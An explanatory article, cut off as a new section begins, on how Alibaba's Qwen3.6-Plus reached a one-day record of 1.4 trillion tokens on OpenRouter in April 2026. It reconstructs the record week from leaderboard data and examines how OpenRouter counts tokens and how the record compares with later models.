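# Qwen3.6-Plus and its record of 1.4 trillion tokens in one day on OpenRouter, April 2026

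## The model, the marketplace and the unit of measurement

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April 2026. It is a large language model, a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Within two days it had processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens in a single day on OpenRouter, a record for one model there. OpenRouter is an online marketplace through which software developers call hundreds of models from different companies. The figure measures an amount of text, and interpreting it further requires some knowledge of what a token is, what OpenRouter does with a request, and what sort of work Alibaba built the model for.

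### Tokens, prompts and replies

Before a language model processes text, its tokenizer, a small program, cuts the text into tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. The tokenizer of Qwen3.5, the generation before Qwen3.6, cuts "The cat sat on the mat" into six tokens, one per word, and the Chinese version into four, according to *Chapter 2 · Tokenization*, an unofficial tutorial on mlx.void.app. Longer words break into pieces. Qwen's own documentation, *Key Concepts*, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization", with the space before the word included in the first piece.

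Qwen's rule of thumb is that a token is three to four characters of English, or 1.5 to 1.8 characters of Chinese. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* estimates about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token for OpenAI's models. At that rate, 1.4 trillion tokens would be roughly a trillion English words. These ratios are loose because code converts differently from prose, and models with different tokenizers can split the same page into different numbers of tokens.

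Developers and their suppliers sort tokens by which way they travel. Prompt tokens, or input, are everything that goes to the model in a request: the question, but also any standing instructions, attached files and earlier turns of the exchange. Completion tokens, or output, are what the model writes in reply. Many recent models, Qwen3.6-Plus among them, also generate text while working towards the reply, and those are reasoning tokens. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, count reasoning tokens as part of the completion and define total volume as prompt plus completion. (Adding all three would count the reasoning twice.)

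OpenRouter currently lists Qwen3.6-Plus at $0.325 per million input tokens and $1.95 per million output tokens, six times as much. In a request with 50,000 prompt tokens and a 1,000-token reply, the prompt costs about 1.6 cents and the reply about 0.2 cents. Input thus makes up nearly nine tenths of the bill despite its lower price. It also makes up 98 percent of the volume, because the total counts input and output tokens equally.

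The context window is the most text a model can take into account in one request. For Qwen3.6-Plus it is one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, while a single reply is limited to 65,536 tokens. A request that fills the window therefore consists overwhelmingly of text for the model to read. OpenAI estimates a sentence or two at 30 tokens, so one such request holds as much text as about 33,000 short questions.

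Few people would type that much into a chat window. Requests of this size come from programs, which reach a model through its API, the interface that lets one piece of software send requests to another. One such program is a coding agent, which uses a model to carry out a software task in many steps and calls it again at each step. Suppose a developer types one sentence asking for a bug fix. The agent sends it to the model along with some of the project's files, and the model returns an action, perhaps a search through the code or a test to run. The agent performs the action, sends back the result, and receives the next action, until the model signals that the fix is in place. Whoever sets up the agent decides how long this loop may run. The launch announcement, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus*, gives a limit of 900 turns for one of Alibaba's own coding tests.

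### What OpenRouter does with a request

Each company that sells access to a model has its own accounts, bills and often API format. A developer who wants to compare models from five companies would ordinarily sign up five times. OpenRouter, which started in early 2023, offers one account and one interface for all of them.

A developer opens an account, buys credits, and gets an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. The developer's program then sends its requests to OpenRouter's address, each with the name of the model it wants. OpenRouter describes itself as a proxy. It forwards each request to a provider, a company whose computers run the model, and returns the reply. If several providers run the same model, OpenRouter chooses one and tries the next if the first returns an error. Qwen3.6-Plus has a single provider, Alibaba Cloud, so every request for it goes there.

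After the reply, the provider reports how many tokens it processed. OpenRouter calculates the cost from the listed price and deducts it from the customer's credits. It also logs the time, the model and the token counts. It does not keep the text of prompts and replies by default, but customers who allow this get a 1 percent discount. The billing metadata therefore cover all customers, while evidence about what a surge of tokens was for comes from a sample. Aubakirova and colleagues based their breakdown by subject on automatic labels for about 0.25 percent of prompts and replies, and the labelling software processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt.

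OpenRouter adds no markup to the providers' prices. It earns its money by adding a fee of 5.5 percent, with a minimum of 80 cents, when customers buy credits. OpenRouter's *Simplifying Our Platform Fee* (2025) introduced this fee. Large customers can instead connect their own provider accounts, and OpenRouter then charges 5 percent of the list price for usage above a monthly allowance. Some models also have a free variant, listed separately with the suffix ":free", which has no per-token charge but has its own usage limits. Tokens used through these variants count toward the volume but bring OpenRouter no fee directly.

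Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimated OpenRouter's annualized revenue at $19 million at the end of 2025 and $50 million in March 2026 (*3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*, 2026). Its estimate for July was $140 million, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), which adds that token volume had nearly tripled since March while revenue per token fell by about 60 percent. These figures are inconsistent, because three times the tokens at 40 percent of the revenue per token would raise revenue by only a fifth, whereas Sacra's revenue estimates nearly tripled. A fall in revenue per token is still plausible, since a flat percentage fee yields less on a cheap token than on an expensive one.

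OpenRouter was growing fast around the time of the record. In its funding announcement of late May, OpenRouter (2026) reported that weekly volume had risen from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens in six months, or from about 0.7 trillion to about 3.6 trillion a day. One model's 1.4 trillion tokens in a day in early April was therefore a very large share of the platform's traffic. By August, when it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe, OpenRouter (2026) had reached more than 10 trillion tokens a day with a staff of 90. The price was more than $7 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026), months after investors had reportedly valued the company at $1.3 billion.

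OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers. The company claimed more than 8 million developers in May and more than 10 million developers and companies in August. Aubakirova and colleagues found that over half of usage came from outside the United States, judging by billing addresses, and that programming and creative roleplay were the two outsized categories. They call the platform a representative lens on how people use language models. That is generous, because OpenRouter's figures exclude people who chat with a model in its maker's own app and companies that buy tokens directly from Alibaba. The researchers are also not neutral, since three of the five work at OpenRouter and the other two at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in it.

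### Qwen3.6-Plus

Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models. Some have open weights, meaning Alibaba publishes the numbers that make up the trained network so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, but Qwen3.6-Plus is closed. Alibaba runs it on its own servers and sells API access through its Alibaba Cloud Model Studio and intermediaries such as OpenRouter. The model accepts text, images and video and returns text. According to its OpenRouter listing, it uses linear attention and a mixture of experts, both of which make long prompts cheaper to serve. With linear attention, the computation needed to relate the parts of a text to one another grows in proportion to the text's length, rather than to the square of the length as in the standard method. In a mixture of experts, only part of the network runs for each token.

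Alibaba Cloud aimed the release at agents. The announcement is subtitled "Towards Real World Agents" and puts agentic coding first among the improvements, meaning programming in which the model plans, runs commands and corrects itself over many steps. The examples range from building web pages to solving problems that span a whole code repository. The one-million-token context window is on by default. The API normally discards the model's reasoning from earlier turns in the conversation, but a new setting keeps all of it. Alibaba recommends this setting for agents, saying it makes decisions more consistent and often saves tokens because the model does not have to repeat its reasoning.

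Alibaba also made the model easy to use in tools that developers already had. Its API accepts requests in OpenAI's format and in Anthropic's, so a developer could run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Qwen3.6-Plus by changing a few settings. The announcement includes setup instructions for Claude Code, for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and for Alibaba's own Qwen Code. It also lists Kilo Code, Cline and OpenCode as compatible. Users who signed in to Qwen Code got 1,000 free calls a day. Those calls went directly to Alibaba, so OpenRouter's count covers only part of the model's use in its first week.

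Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Plus on 16 February 2026, according to *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of models. Its successor, Qwen3.6-Plus, went on sale six and a half weeks later, on 2 April, according to its OpenRouter page, *Qwen3.6 Plus*. Alibaba promised to release smaller open versions within days, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B followed the same month.

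Qwen3.7-Max followed Qwen3.6-Plus in May, as reported in CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.7-Max agent model to tackle complex AI workflows* (2026), and Qwen3.8-Max was out by early August. On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a closed flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) lists its price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. The latest release is Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small model with open weights, described in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Qwen3.6-Plus is still on sale at OpenRouter, alongside 39 other Qwen text models.

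### Why people watch usage rankings

With releases at this pace, claims of superiority are common. Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) likens the Chinese market to the American one, with a new model every week that supposedly beats the last. The usual evidence is a table of benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of test tasks. The company that makes the model usually chooses and runs the tests. Alibaba disclosed in the notes to its April scores that it used its own agent software for some of the coding tests, corrected tasks it considered faulty in a public benchmark, and included two benchmarks of its own. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling how much of a lead would remain if someone else set up the tests.

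OpenRouter compiles its usage counts from its own traffic, which comes from developers using models for work. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that such data is needed because what models can do is well documented, but there is little systematic evidence of what people do with them. OpenRouter has a stake in the total, since it quotes token volume to investors and buyers, and it has launch partnerships with some of the labs. But it sells access to all the models in the ranking, so it has less reason than Alibaba to want Alibaba's model in first place.

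Switching is also easy. On OpenRouter, a developer can change models by editing the model's name in the request, with no new contract or account. Developers can leave a disappointing model the same day, so a climb up the ranking can suggest that they are satisfied with it. But they can also send a model a great deal of traffic while they are still deciding whether to keep using it. Aubakirova and colleagues found that jumps in usage of the open models of 2025 lasted beyond the weeks of release, and took this as a sign that developers had put the models into real products. A one-day record cannot support that inference, which needs weeks of data.

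## What was recorded between 30 March and 5 April 2026

A preview of Qwen3.6-Plus appeared on OpenRouter on Monday 30 March as "Qwen3.6 Plus Preview (free)". Alibaba released the finished model on Thursday 2 April, and OpenRouter listed it that day as "Qwen3.6 Plus (free)". This second listing set the record. Tokens were free on both listings. OpenRouter counted the two separately, so measuring how fast use of the model grew requires combining the counts.

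OpenRouter overwrites its public pages with new figures, but copies from several days of that week survive. Its leaderboard, *AI Model Rankings* (2026), shows each model's total tokens over seven days, while each model's own page shows its tokens for a single day. The press took its numbers from OpenRouter's rankings and a social media post by the company.

### The preview

The earliest count, from the day the preview appeared, was 8.88 billion prompt tokens and about 0.15 billion tokens of reasoning and replies, according to its model page, OpenRouter's *Qwen* (2026). The count was probably still running, so the day's final figure may have been much higher. By 1 April the page showed 605 billion prompt tokens in a day. Alibaba had not yet formally released the model, but the preview had nearly caught up with the platform's leading model at the time, MiMo V2 Pro from the Chinese electronics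 company Xiaomi. MiMo V2 Pro had just averaged about 630 billion tokens a day, based on its weekly total of 4.39 trillion.

The leaderboard helps fill in the days between these readings. It appears to cover the seven complete days before the date it is viewed. For instance, Global Times' *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026) pairs a screenshot from 6 April with figures for 30 March to 5 April. The copy of 8 April should therefore cover 1 to 7 April. It lists the preview at 1.18 trillion tokens, 154 percent more than in the previous seven days. Dividing 1.18 by 2.54 gives about 0.46 trillion for the previous period, all of it from 30 and 31 March, since the preview did not exist earlier. Together the two amounts make 1.64 trillion, the preview's total in the press reports.

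The preview had already reached 1.64 trillion tokens on the 3 April leaderboard, so its traffic had practically stopped by the end of 2 April, presumably because the finished model had replaced it. This leaves 1.18 trillion tokens for 1 and 2 April together. The 605 billion reading is too large for 31 March, so it must be for 1 April. That leaves at most 0.57 trillion for 2 April. A copy of the model page from that day, probably made before the day was over, shows 188 billion prompt tokens.

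### The release and the record day

China News Service, a state news agency, reported the record on 4 April, and Eastmoney republished the report as *阿里千问3.6Plus大模型登顶全球模型调用排行榜首* (2026). According to the report, Alibaba released the model on the morning of 2 April, and the finished version went live on OpenRouter that evening. Use then rose by 711 percent and passed 1.4 trillion tokens in a day, which put the model at the top of the daily ranking.

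OpenRouter counts its days in UTC, which is eight hours behind China. An evening launch in China falls between about 10:00 and 16:00 UTC, leaving only eight to fourteen hours of the model's first day on OpenRouter. A copy of its model page from 2 April shows 37.6 billion prompt tokens, an early count from that partial day.

Global Times wrote that the model topped the daily ranking on Saturday 4 April, but the tokens very probably date from Friday 3 April. A UTC day ends at 8 a.m. in China, so for most of Saturday there, the latest complete day was Friday. A later version of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* says that the daily table covers "the most recent complete day" and compares it with the day before. If the table worked the same way in April, reporters who read it on Saturday saw Friday's tokens, and the 711 percent figure came from comparing Friday with Thursday.

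The weekly total supports Friday as the record day. The finished model's listing processed 4.6 trillion tokens by the end of Sunday 5 April. If Saturday was the record day and Friday the baseline for the 711 percent increase, Friday would have had only about 0.17 trillion tokens. Thursday could have had at most 0.82 trillion, because the listing was not yet among the top ten on 3 April and the tenth model had that much. Sunday would then have needed more than 2 trillion tokens, far above the new record, and press reports from the following days mention no such jump. If Friday was the record day, the total does not require one.

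The Friday date for the record is still an inference, though a strong one. China News Service included a screenshot of OpenRouter's post in its report, but the caption gives neither the date of the post nor the day it refers to.

The table below shows the week under this interpretation. The weekly totals and the record are published figures. The rest follow from the arithmetic above, except the new listing's 0.17 trillion on 2 April, which is derived from the 711 percent figure.

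| Day (UTC) | Preview, trillion tokens | Finished model, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 31 March | about 0.46 together | not yet listed |
| 1 April | 0.61 to 0.99 | not yet listed |
| 2 April | 0.19 to 0.57 | about 0.17 |
| 3 April | almost none | more than 1.4 |
| 4 and 5 April | almost none | about 3 together |
| Whole week | 1.64 | 4.6 |

The high traffic lasted beyond the record day. If the new listing had about 0.17 trillion tokens on Thursday, it averaged nearly 1.5 trillion a day from Friday to Sunday, and Saturday or Sunday may well have exceeded the reported record. Even if Thursday's total was 0.82 trillion, the highest total consistent with the leaderboard, the three-day average would still be about 1.26 trillion.

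Daily usage fell soon afterwards. By the end of 7 April the listing's total was 6.27 trillion tokens. Monday and Tuesday accounted for 1.67 trillion of that, or roughly 0.84 trillion a day. A copy of the model page from Monday shows 801 billion prompt tokens, which is consistent with that drop.

### The rise of 711 percent

China News Service did not give a baseline for the 711 percent rise or say who had calculated it. A 711 percent rise makes the later figure 8.11 times the earlier one, so a record of 1.4 trillion tokens implies a baseline of about 173 billion. If the record was closer to 1.5 trillion, the baseline was about 185 billion.

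Either number is a believable total for the new listing's first evening. The listing had passed 37 billion prompt tokens at some point on Thursday, with hours left in the day. The preview's reading of 188 billion on the same day is also close, but 8.11 times that is more than 1.5 trillion, and a reporter with that figure is unlikely to have written "more than 1.4 trillion". Someone most likely read the percentage off OpenRouter's daily table, which compared the listing's first full day with the partial day before.

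Much of the increase would then come from the listing running for more hours on Friday than on Thursday. If it processed 173 billion tokens in eight to fourteen hours on Thursday, it handled between 12 and 22 billion an hour. On Friday, 1.4 trillion tokens over 24 hours works out at about 58 billion an hour. The hourly rate would still have grown fast, by a factor of roughly three to five, but well below the roughly eightfold rise in the daily total.

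The preview accounts for another part of the growth. Many of its users presumably moved to the new listing after Thursday night, and their tokens there counted as growth from a low starting point. Together the two listings processed about 1.35 trillion tokens on Wednesday and Thursday, or nearly 0.7 trillion a day. Friday's 1.4 trillion was about twice that. If the preview and the finished version count as the same model, doubling better describes how much developers' use of Qwen3.6-Plus grew after its release.

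Percentages of this size are common for new listings. On 27 March, the leaderboard showed MiMo V2 Pro's weekly growth at 1,339 percent, because the model had processed so few tokens the week before. A week later its growth was down to 46 percent, although it was processing more tokens than ever.

### What OpenRouter said about the record

According to China News Service, OpenRouter said that more than 1.4 trillion tokens in a day was a record for the platform and that the model had given the strongest performance of any new model. The period covered by the second claim is unclear. In Eastmoney's copy of the report, the Chinese for "strongest new model performance" is in quotation marks, but the Chinese for "in history" is outside them. The caption under the screenshot repeats the quoted words without mentioning a period. The reporter may therefore have added "in history", and OpenRouter may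 have meant only the strongest debut of the year.

In practice the two versions mean almost the same thing. In late 2025, all the models on OpenRouter together were processing just over 1 trillion tokens a day, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, so no model launched before 2026 could have had a 1.4-trillion-token debut there. The strongest debut of 2026 by volume was therefore also the strongest in OpenRouter's history up to that point.

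Qwen3.6-Plus was also very probably the first model to process a trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one day. China News Service did not claim this, and the new record does not prove it, because the old record could also have been above a trillion. The most likely model to have had an earlier trillion-token day is MiMo V2 Pro. In its best week on the surviving leaderboards, 27 March to 2 April, it processed 4.79 trillion tokens, an average of less than 0.7 trillion a day, so it could have exceeded a trillion on one of those days only if its traffic was very uneven. The next model on that leaderboard, apart from the Qwen preview, processed 1.38 trillion in the whole week.

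The record has since been broken many times. Chu (2026) reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October, an average of almost 6 trillion a day.

The listing that set the record was free for both input and output. This contradicts China News Service's description of OpenRouter's ranking as a count of tokens that developers and companies buy with hard cash.

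### The weekly totals

The first reports on the whole week appeared on Monday 6 April. GMT8 Press' *The number of calls to large AI models in China increased* (2026) ranked the finished model first with 4.6 trillion tokens and the preview third with 1.64 trillion, out of 27 trillion for all models. Global Times published the same numbers on Tuesday, and The Manila Times' *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026) largely repeated the Global Times text on Wednesday.

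Three outlets published the same numbers, but this does not count as three separate confirmations. GMT8 Press attributed the figure of 27 trillion tokens to OpenRouter, while Global Times more carefully called it a media calculation from OpenRouter data and cited the National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, for related figures. The totals for the two Qwen listings are better supported, because OpenRouter's own leaderboards show 1.64 trillion for the preview and are consistent with 4.6 trillion for the finished model. The 27 trillion is at least plausible, since OpenRouter reported 25 trillion a week in late May.

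The 27 trillion figure covers only traffic through OpenRouter, though all three outlets wrongly presented it as worldwide use of AI models. OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, which comes to some 60 trillion a week.

The finished model accounted for about 17 percent of OpenRouter's tokens that week, even though it was available for less than four days. The finished model and the preview together accounted for 23 percent. OpenRouter averaged about 3.9 trillion tokens a day that week, so the record day's 1.4 trillion equalled more than a third of an average day's traffic.

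The press reports also said that the platform's weekly token volume had grown by 18.9 percent, which implies an increase of about 4.3 trillion from about 22.7 trillion the week before. The two Qwen listings were new that week and processed 6.2 trillion tokens, so all other models combined must have processed nearly 2 trillion fewer than in the previous week.

MiMo V2 Pro could account for all of that loss. Its total fell from 4.39 trillion tokens in the seven days to 31 March to 1.76 trillion in the seven days to 7 April. Some of its users may have switched to Qwen3.6-Plus, but weekly totals cannot show whether they did. The platform's total traffic grew by at least two thirds of the Qwen traffic, so at least that share was not transferred from other models.

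## How OpenRouter counts tokens and what makes a record

OpenRouter follows the same steps to count every model's tokens, but some of its counting rules affect how the April record of 1.4 trillion compares with other models' totals. Comparisons with later months also have to account for the platform's growth.

### From a request to the leaderboard

OpenRouter's count starts from the log entry it makes for each request. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, the entry includes the token counts and details such as whether the program cancelled the reply partway. Providers report the token counts, so Alibaba Cloud supplied the numbers for Alibaba's own record. Customers of a paid listing would see inflated counts on their bills, while users of a free one have less reason to check. Nothing suggests that Alibaba's counts were wrong, and OpenRouter could check them because all the text passes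 through its system.

OpenRouter then adds up each request's prompt and completion tokens, but it leaves private requests out of the public totals. *LLM Rankings*, the September 2026 version of OpenRouter's leaderboard page, describes these only as requests that a user or app keeps private. *Data API*, OpenRouter's guide for people who download the figures, lists private models, private endpoints (connections to a model that are closed to the public) and zero-data-retention traffic, meaning requests whose text the provider must not store. The leaderboard therefore covers less than OpenRouter's billing records. Companies with strict confidentiality rules are the most likely to choose these options, so the leaderboard probably understates the use of the models they prefer.

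OpenRouter adds up the remaining tokens for each calendar day in UTC, with a separate total for each variant of a model. It sometimes revises these totals when it refreshes its data. Anyone with an OpenRouter key can download the data back to 1 January 2025 and check the current figure for the record day.

Sources from before April 2026 document only part of this method. In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues defined token volume as prompt plus completion tokens and used UTC, but they were describing their own study, not the leaderboard. By June 2026, OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* stated that the leaderboard used the same sum, counted by UTC day, listed variants in separate rows and relied on providers' tokenizers. The September version of the leaderboard page states that private requests are excluded.

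OpenRouter may have followed all these rules long before it wrote them down. The leaderboards from that week in April show that it already gave free listings their own rows. No similar evidence shows whether it already excluded private requests, so the record may include them. If OpenRouter began excluding them only later, comparing April's totals with autumn's understates the platform's growth.

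### Separate totals for versions of one model

OpenRouter totals each listing separately, so a company can lose places in the ranking by splitting a model's traffic between listings. Qwen3.6-Plus had separate listings for the preview and the finished model. It still ranked first in the week of its release, but its total for that week looked a quarter smaller than it was.

Listing versions of a model separately can also hide a new high. V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was averaging almost 6 trillion tokens a day in early October. OpenRouter then listed an updated version, dated 17 October, separately as V4.1 Flash 1017. In a daily table from late October, the new version ranked first with 5.42 trillion tokens and the old one third with 2.21 trillion. Neither reached the earlier average, but together they processed 7.63 trillion tokens, about 30 percent more than that average.

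Moves between free and paid listings have a similar effect. In the weekly table of the same date, the free listing of M3.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is fourth with 12.6 trillion tokens, an average of 1.8 trillion a day. It is missing from the daily table, where tenth place required only 0.625 trillion, so it had lost most of its traffic by the end of the week. The paid listing is in the daily table with 0.678 trillion, twice its total of the day before.

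New listings also produce the enormous growth rates described earlier. OpenRouter's table of trending models now includes only models with at least a million tokens in the latest week, so that "a small base cannot produce a large percentage". A small base still can, because the minimum applies to the latest week, while growth is measured from the week before. A model that goes from 100,000 tokens to 2 million would qualify with a rise of 1,900 percent.

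### Each provider's own tokens

Suppose another company's tokenizer splits "tokenization" into "token", "iz" and "ation", while Qwen's splits it into "token" and "ization". The word then adds three tokens to the other model's total and two to the Qwen model's. Over a long text these differences partly even out, but they can remain substantial. Qwen's rule of thumb of three to four characters per token gives an idea of the scale. A text of 12 million English characters comes to 4 million tokens at three characters each and 3 million at four.

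OpenRouter warns in its data documentation that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable, so close results in the ranking mean little. In the late-October weekly table, Hy4 preview from the Chinese internet company Tencent and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI both have 9 trillion tokens, but one may well have handled noticeably more text than the other.

The April record was so large that differences between tokenizers matter little. The nearest rival, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, averaged less than 0.7 trillion tokens a day in its best week. For the two models to have handled equal amounts of text, Xiaomi's tokenizer would have had to produce half as many tokens as Alibaba's from the same text. A model's totals from different days can be compared directly if its tokenizer has not changed.

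### Tokens and requests

A token total is also a poor measure of how many requests a model received. One request to Qwen3.6-Plus can hold about a million tokens, so the record could have come from about 1.4 million requests of that length or from 1.4 billion requests of 1,000 tokens each. The true number is somewhere in between and depends on how much text developers' programs put into each prompt.

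OpenRouter's market-share chart counts requests, so it can rank companies differently from the token ranking. The table below compares the two for late October. The request shares are for the week beginning 19 October, and the token figures are the sum of each company's listings in the weekly top ten. The companies' full token totals are higher because they also have models outside the top ten.

| Company | Share of requests | Tokens in the weekly top ten, trillion |
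|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 26.5% | 52.8 |
| OpenAI | 18.5% | 9.0 |
| Z.ai | 10.7% | 19.0 |
| Anthropic | 5.5% | 8.2 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 4.7% | none |
| Mistral AI | 2.0% | none |
| MiniMax | 2.0% | 12.6 |
| Tencent | 1.8% | 9.0 |

MiniMax had more tokens in the top ten than Anthropic but only slightly more than a third as many requests. OpenAI and Tencent each had one model in the top ten, with 9 trillion tokens each, but OpenAI as a whole received ten times as many requests as Tencent. Alibaba's Qwen models received more requests than MiniMax and Tencent combined, though none ranked in the top ten by tokens. Developers were evidently sending many fairly short requests, spread over dozens of Qwen models.

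Jev 1.13, a model from TypeSafe, is a more extreme example. In OpenRouter's chart of requests in the 10,000-token size class, it had 603 million requests in one week, more than any other named model, but it is also missing from the top ten by tokens.

Early in 2026, OpenRouter labelled its market-share chart as token share. The chart has changed since the spring, so a market share quoted around the time of the record may not be comparable with one from October. OpenRouter points out that neither tokens nor requests measure users or spending.

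### How long the record lasted

Qwen3.6-Plus may have beaten its own record the following weekend. Otherwise, the record lasted about 100 days, until July, when Tencent's Hy3 became the first other model known to have broken it.

No model was close to the April record in mid-June. DeepSeek V4 Flash led the week of 15 to 21 June with 4.94 trillion tokens, according to 宋 (2026) in *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑*, a report for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. That averages 0.71 trillion a day, about half the record, even though the platform's total traffic had grown by 73 percent.

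Tencent released the finished version of Hy3 on 6 July, and it was free on OpenRouter for a limited time. Its usage kept rising over the first three days, according to 财新网's *腾讯新模型Hy3调用量激增 混元调度算力扩容* (2026). 宋 (2026) reports in *连续七周增长！中国大模型周调用量达27.58万亿Token，是美国的四倍以上* that the free listing processed 6.13 trillion tokens in its first week. In the second week, 13 to 19 July, it processed 11.5 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *调用量连续八周增长！中国大模型单周包揽全球前五 腾讯Hy3 (free)蝉联第一* (2026), Eastmoney's copy of another National Business Daily report. That is an average of 1.64 trillion a day, and at least one day must have reached the average, so the April record of 1.4 trillion had been broken by 19 July at the latest.

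Hy3 probably first passed 1.4 trillion tokens in a day around 12 July. If its traffic grew by the same amount every day from launch, its first-week total of 6.13 trillion means a daily increase of about 0.22 trillion. It would then have processed 1.31 trillion tokens on Saturday 11 July and 1.53 trillion on Sunday. Real traffic is less regular, so the date could easily be off by a few days.

Weekly totals cannot rule out an earlier one-day spike by another new model. Qwen3.6-Plus set its record in a week when its listing totaled only 4.6 trillion tokens, and a few models approached or passed that total in May and June. But most of these had been available for weeks, and a model with steady traffic needs 9.8 trillion tokens a week to average 1.4 trillion a day.

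Such totals became common after July. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 processed 10.5 trillion tokens in a week of late July, or 1.5 trillion a day, according to 每日经济新闻's *中国产品包揽全球大模型调用量前五 国产大模型调用量全球领先* (2026). In August an anonymous free model called Ox Alpha processed 11.6 trillion in its first three days, according to *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026), a column by 未来科技界 on the technology site DoNews. That averages nearly 3.9 trillion a day, a far bigger debut than Qwen3.6-Plus had. On one ordinary day in late October, four models exceeded 1.4 trillion tokens and a fifth matched it.

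The main reason is OpenRouter's growth. A model's daily token count is its share of the platform's traffic multiplied by total traffic. In early January the platform processed 6.4 trillion tokens a week, or about 0.9 trillion a day, so no model could have reached 1.4 trillion in a day. In the week of the record, 1.4 trillion was 36 percent of an average day's traffic. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026), the platform processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, so 1.4 trillion was less than 5 percent of an average day's traffic.

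| Week ending | Platform total, trillion tokens | 1.4 trillion as share of an average day | Leading listing | Its tokens that week, trillion | Its share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April | 27 | 36% | Qwen3.6 Plus (free) | 4.6 | 17% |
| 21 June | 46.7 | 21% | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.94 | 11% |
| 12 July | 54.6 | 18% | Hy3 (free) | 6.13 | 11% |
| 19 July | 62.2 | 16% | Hy3 (free) | 11.5 | 18% |
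| 23 August | 93.4 | 10% | Ox Alpha and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (tied) | 11.6 each | 12% each |
| 22 November | 210 | 5% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 65 | 31% |

The press calculates the platform totals from OpenRouter's data, and they are not exact. National Business Daily reported 18.25 percent growth in the week to 19 July, which implies 52.6 trillion tokens the week before, but a week earlier it had reported 54.6 trillion. Either OpenRouter had restated its figures or the newspaper made a mistake.

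Traffic grew almost eightfold in the 33 weeks from early April to late November, doubling about every eleven weeks. At that rate, a model whose share of traffic stays constant reaches a new high nearly every week. The April record lasted as long as it did because usage was spread more evenly across models in June. The leading model then had only 11 percent of the traffic and would have needed 21 percent to average 1.4 trillion tokens a day.

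### Share of the day's traffic

A model's share of the tokens OpenRouter processes in a day is a fairer basis for comparing records than its token count, because the share adjusts for the platform's growth. Readers can calculate it from OpenRouter's downloadable data, which gives daily figures for each of the top 50 models and a combined figure for the others.

Qwen3.6-Plus processed an estimated 32 percent of OpenRouter's tokens on 3 April, the record day. All the other models together processed about 20.8 trillion tokens that week, or just under 3 trillion a day, so adding Qwen3.6-Plus's 1.4 trillion gives a total of about 4.4 trillion for the day. The figure of 36 percent is too high because it compares the model's best day with an average day, and the surge itself made the record day busier than average. If the other models were busier on weekdays than at weekends, Qwen3.6-Plus's share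 that Friday was slightly lower than 32 percent.

Measured by share of traffic, the record has held up much better than it has by raw token count. Hy3 averaged 18 percent of traffic in the week when it certainly exceeded 1.4 trillion tokens. Ox Alpha had about a quarter over its first three days, estimated the same way. On the late-October day when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 5.42 trillion tokens, the top ten models alone processed 16.9 trillion, so its share was at most 32 percent.

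The same DeepSeek model averaged 9.3 trillion tokens a day in the week to 22 November. That is more than six times the April record, but about the same share of traffic, at 31 percent. DeepSeek's result is still more impressive because the model kept that share for a whole week, while Qwen3.6-Plus had 23 percent over its release week, even with the preview included. The two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash together had 38 percent.

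A model's share of OpenRouter's total is also an imperfect measure, because the total adds up tokens from many different tokenizers. OpenRouter recommends treating its combined figure for models outside the top 50 as only a rough magnitude. The total also leaves out private traffic, so a model's share of it can differ from its share of everything OpenRouter handles. Splitting a model into several listings lowers each listing's share as well as its token count.

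A model's share also depends on which other models are available. If a marketplace has only one model, that model's share is 100 percent, so ranking all of OpenRouter's history by share would favour its early years, when it had fewer models and customers. A free model can also attract traffic that would not otherwise exist. Those tokens add to both the model's count and the platform's total, so the model's share rises even if no developer stops using another model.

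## Coding agents and repeated prompts

About 98 percent of the tokens that Qwen3.6-Plus processed on OpenRouter in its first week were prompt tokens, text that developers' programs sent to it. The model generated the other 2 percent. Much of the prompt text probably came from agents, which resend the same material at every step of a task, and OpenRouter counts it every time.

### Prompts, reasoning and replies

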